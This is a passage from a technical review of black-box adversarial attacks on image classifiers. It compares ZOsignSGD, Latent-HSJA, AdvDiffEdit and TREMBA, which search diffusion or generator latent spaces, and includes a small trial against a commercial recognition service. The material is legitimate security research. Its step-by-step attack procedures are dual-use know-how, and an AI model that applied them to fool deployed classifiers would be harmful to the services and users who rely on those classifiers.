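Chen and colleagues varied the settings of ZOsignSGD on ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The two networks' average accuracy was 53.9% after 180 queries, 22.4% after 360 and 7.4% after 1,440.

How the attacker divides the queries also affects accuracy. With one denoising step and two searches of 60 queries each (120 in total), accuracy was 45.8%. With six searches of 30 queries each (180 in total), it was 53.9%. The shorter searches probably did worse because they allowed only one update of 0.05 per number, half the permitted change.

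Raising the bound on the change to each number in the code from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4%, but larger bounds did not lower it further. The attack mostly fails at the smallest bound, so its success depends on the size of the bound as well as the quality of the gradient estimate.

The bound of 0.1 applies to each search separately, so the six changes can add up to more. To test this effect, Chen and colleagues also used all the queries on the first noisy code, with a single bound for the whole attack. With a bound of 0.1, this version left ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy, compared with 21.8% for the usual method. With a bound of 0.15, it left 20.9%. Spreading the search over several steps therefore seems to help largely by allowing a bigger total change. It also saves computing time, because the single-bound version has to run the remaining denoising steps for every query.

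None of these attacks limits how much the pixels can change. ZOsignSGD's typical change was 17.5/255, so at least some images contain changes above 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet bound. Much of this change comes from encoding and decoding the image, as it did for attacks that used gradients. SimBA barely alters the code, but its images still had a typical change of 15.2/255. If the search and the reconstruction error change the image in unrelated directions, ZOsignSGD's search adds about 9/255.

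The study also doesn't include a white-box attack on the same victims. The closest comparison is Jiang and colleagues' white-box tests of APA-GC, which fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images, leaving 0.3% accuracy. ZOsignSGD left 10.9% accuracy on ResNet-50 with 720 queries. But the two attacks change the code in different ways and by different amounts, so the gap of about ten points doesn't measure how much access to the gradient helps by itself. Measuring that would require running the same loop twice with the same bounds, once with estimated gradients and once with exact ones.

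The query attack also worked on four adversarially trained Inception-type networks. Their accuracy fell from 83.2% to 9.6% after 720 queries, compared with 16.5% under APA-GC. These networks are older, and none is among the nine robust models that Djilani and colleagues tested.

### Changing the prompt as well as the code

The denoising steps normally make the attack harder, because the prompt names the true class. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of making these steps help the attack instead. In one, adaptive-target guidance, the attacker queries the victim model to find the wrong class with the highest probability, then steers the generator partly towards that class. This takes one extra query per denoising step. With 725 queries in total, the stronger of two settings reduced average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%.

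Such guidance could change what the picture shows. If the victim's second choice for a dog is "wolf", the generator adds wolf-like features, and the label "wolf" may become partly correct. This is less worrying at the weaker setting, where guidance without any search of the code rarely changed the label, leaving ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy and ViT-B with 88.8%. The stronger setting gave the best results but lowered image quality more. The study relies on automatic quality measures, which were a poor substitute for human judges in Fazlija and colleagues' experiment.

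The other method, target-search guidance, looks for a small change to the prompt's numerical representation, using up to 61 more queries per denoising step. With 665 queries in total, ZOsignSGD left the classifier with 15.4% accuracy, so using those queries on the code would have worked better. SimBA benefited more, leaving 55.0% accuracy, compared with 70.8% after 720 queries on the code alone. Searching the prompt can be a better use of queries when an attack searches the code badly.

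### Attacks that see only the label

HopSkipJump can also run in a latent space. The resulting attack, Latent-HSJA, originally searched the codes of a different kind of generator, and Chen and colleagues adapted it to diffusion. More queries made it less successful against ResNet-50:

| Queries | Accuracy left by Latent-HSJA | Accuracy left by ZOsignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 37.9% | 20.8% |
| 720 | 39.4% | 10.3% |
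| 1,440 | 41.8% | not tested |
| 3,600 | 41.3% | not tested |
| 7,200 | 45.2% | not tested |

The cause is rounding. Latent-HSJA ends at the decision boundary, where the victim classifier only just gives the wrong label. Saving the image in the usual 8-bit format rounds each brightness value to one of 256 levels, and this tiny change makes the classifier label many images correctly again. With more queries, the attack moves closer to the original image, and more of the results stop working after rounding.

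These figures therefore understate what an attacker who sees only labels can do. An online service usually receives images already in 8-bit format, so a real attacker would round each candidate before sending it and keep only changes that still worked. Stopping slightly beyond the boundary would also help. In a separate test, ordinary HopSkipJump in pixel space fooled ResNet-50 on 92.0% of saved images after 5,000 queries, so an attack that follows the boundary does not have to lose around 40% of images.

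That test comes from *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026), which introduced AdvDiffEdit. AdvDiffEdit searches with random noise rather than following the boundary. The attacker adds noise to the photo's code, uses the generator to quickly estimate the denoised picture, and sends that estimate to the victim. After up to 50 failures, the attacker tries stronger noise. Once a noise pattern produces a wrong label, the attacker makes small random changes to it, keeping those that bring the picture closer to the original without restoring the correct label. The attacker then runs the full denoising process, checks the label again, and repeats the procedure with weaker noise if the label is now correct.

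AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of images with roughly 1,000 queries each. Its images had an average L2 distance of 62.1 from the originals, compared with 71.4 for pixel HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, 62.1 is a typical change of about 41/255 per color value, far outside any usual bound. HopSkipJump's average distance fell to 10.9 after 20,000 queries. AdvDiffEdit stops at its first success, so more queries would not bring its images closer to the originals.

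The attack's success rate depends heavily on how much noise the attacker may add. In a version without the refinement stage, Wang and Cullina capped the noise strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded 5.6% of the time with a cap of 0.3, 35.5% with 0.4, 75.4% with 0.5 and 97.3% with 0.6. At the higher strengths, the generator redraws much of the picture, and some random redrawings might fool the classifier without any search. Counting how often a single random edit changes the label would show how much the queries contribute.

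The large changes AdvDiffEdit makes to images transfer well to other classifiers. Images it made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled ViT-B on 56.4% of attempts and Swin-B on 50.3%, compared with 5.5% and 5.3% for pixel HopSkipJump.

### Searching a code within a pixel bound

Some attacks search a code but keep the finished image within a pixel bound, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the search space from that of a larger change. The clearest example is TREMBA, from Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*. Its decoder D produces the noise to add to a photo, instead of a whole picture:

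δ = ε · tanh(D(z)).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the decoder outputs 2 for some brightness value, tanh gives 0.96 and the brightness changes by 0.96ε. Every code z therefore gives a change within the bound ε.

Huang and Zhang use 49,000 ImageNet photos to train an encoder and a decoder together to fool surrogate models. The encoder turns a photo into a code, and the decoder turns the code into adversarial noise. To attack a new victim, the attacker starts from the encoder's code for the photo and improves it with natural evolution strategies (NES), using the victim's scores. If the noise from the starting code fools the victim, the attack takes one query.

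The TREMBA paper compared its attack with NES in pixel space on four undefended ImageNet networks, at ε = 8/255. One version of pixel NES started from a transfer attack on the same surrogate models that TREMBA used. The paper also tested AutoZOOM, which searches the latent space of a network trained only to reconstruct images. The table gives the average number of queries per image for untargeted attacks, counting each failure as 50,000 queries, the limit.

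| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES on pixels | 924 | 1,255 | 1,235 | 872 |
| NES on pixels, from a transferred image | 441 | 827 | 838 | 733 |
| AutoZOOM | 5,184 | 3,754 | 4,567 | 4,213 |
| TREMBA | 88 | 183 | 172 | 61 |

NES on pixels needed 7 to 14 times as many queries as TREMBA, though both used the same perturbation bound and estimated gradients the same way. TREMBA's better starting point explains only part of this gap, since NES still needed about 5 to 12 times as many queries when it started from a transferred image.

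AutoZOOM shows that searching a smaller space is not enough to guarantee fewer queries. It failed on 4% to 6% of images, and the queries spent on those images account for about half of its average query counts. Even its successful attacks took roughly 2,000 to 2,400 queries, about twice as many as plain NES.

The formula for searching coarse patterns can explain TREMBA's advantage. If the searched directions span m dimensions and contain a share s of the gradient's squared length, then E[cos²] = s · n/m. AutoZOOM has a small m, but its decoder was trained to produce ordinary images, so s may be small as well. TREMBA's decoder was trained to produce noise that fools classifiers, which should make s much larger for any victim with similar weaknesses. Huang and Zhang didn't measure s, but they varied the code size and concluded that the smaller dimension wasn't the only source of the advantage.

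The learned patterns helped even more in targeted attacks. When the target was "tench", a fish, TREMBA's noise contained patterns like fish scales. TREMBA needed about 850 to 1,200 queries on average, compared with 10,000 to 14,000 for NES on pixels. However, each target class needs its own trained encoder and decoder. In a small trial of untargeted attacks on Google's commercial image-recognition service at ε = 0.05, TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten images with an average of eight queries, while NES succeeded on seven with an average of 245.

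AdvFlow, another attack with a pixel bound, applies NES to the code of a normalising flow, a generator that can run exactly in reverse. An exactly reversible network has as many numbers in its code as in its image, so the search has as many dimensions as in pixel space unless the attacker works at a lower resolution. AdvFlow needed a great many queries in tests by Zheng and colleagues, which fits the n/d rule.

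### When the code comes from the wrong surrogates

TREMBA's dependence on its surrogates is a serious weakness when the victim was trained differently. Djilani and colleagues used a version built on four ordinary networks: VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. At ε = 4/255, its success rate was 89.56% on an undefended ResNet-50 but only 3.56% on a robust one, where Square Attack reached 16.05%.

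Adversarial training makes a network resist the kind of noise that fools ordinary networks, and TREMBA's decoder has learned to produce mostly that kind, so s is probably close to zero for a robust victim. More queries improve the estimate only within the patterns the decoder can produce, which would explain why quadrupling the query limit helped TREMBA so little. Square Attack is less restricted because its patches can combine into a much wider range of patterns.

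With a decoder trained on a robust surrogate, searching a latent space can succeed more often than searching pixels against a robust network. Huang and Zhang trained the decoder for their attack, TREMBA, on a robust ResNet-152 and attacked a robust ResNeXt-101 at 8/255. TREMBA succeeded on 49.59% of images, compared with 29.72% for NES on pixels. At the same bound, Djilani and colleagues used a version of TREMBA built on ordinary networks, which fooled a robust ResNet-50 on only 9.52% of images. The two studies attacked different networks, and Huang and Zhang allowed 50,000 queries instead of about 4,000, so the surrogate may not explain the whole difference.

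The mismatch does less harm when the surrogates are robust and the target is undefended. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, this pairing reduced TREMBA's success rate on ResNet-50 only to 67.54%, a much smaller drop than that of BASES, the other attack that combined surrogates with queries. TREMBA's search may have made up for some of the mismatch, since an undefended network is vulnerable to so many kinds of noise that even a poorly chosen latent space often contains one that works.
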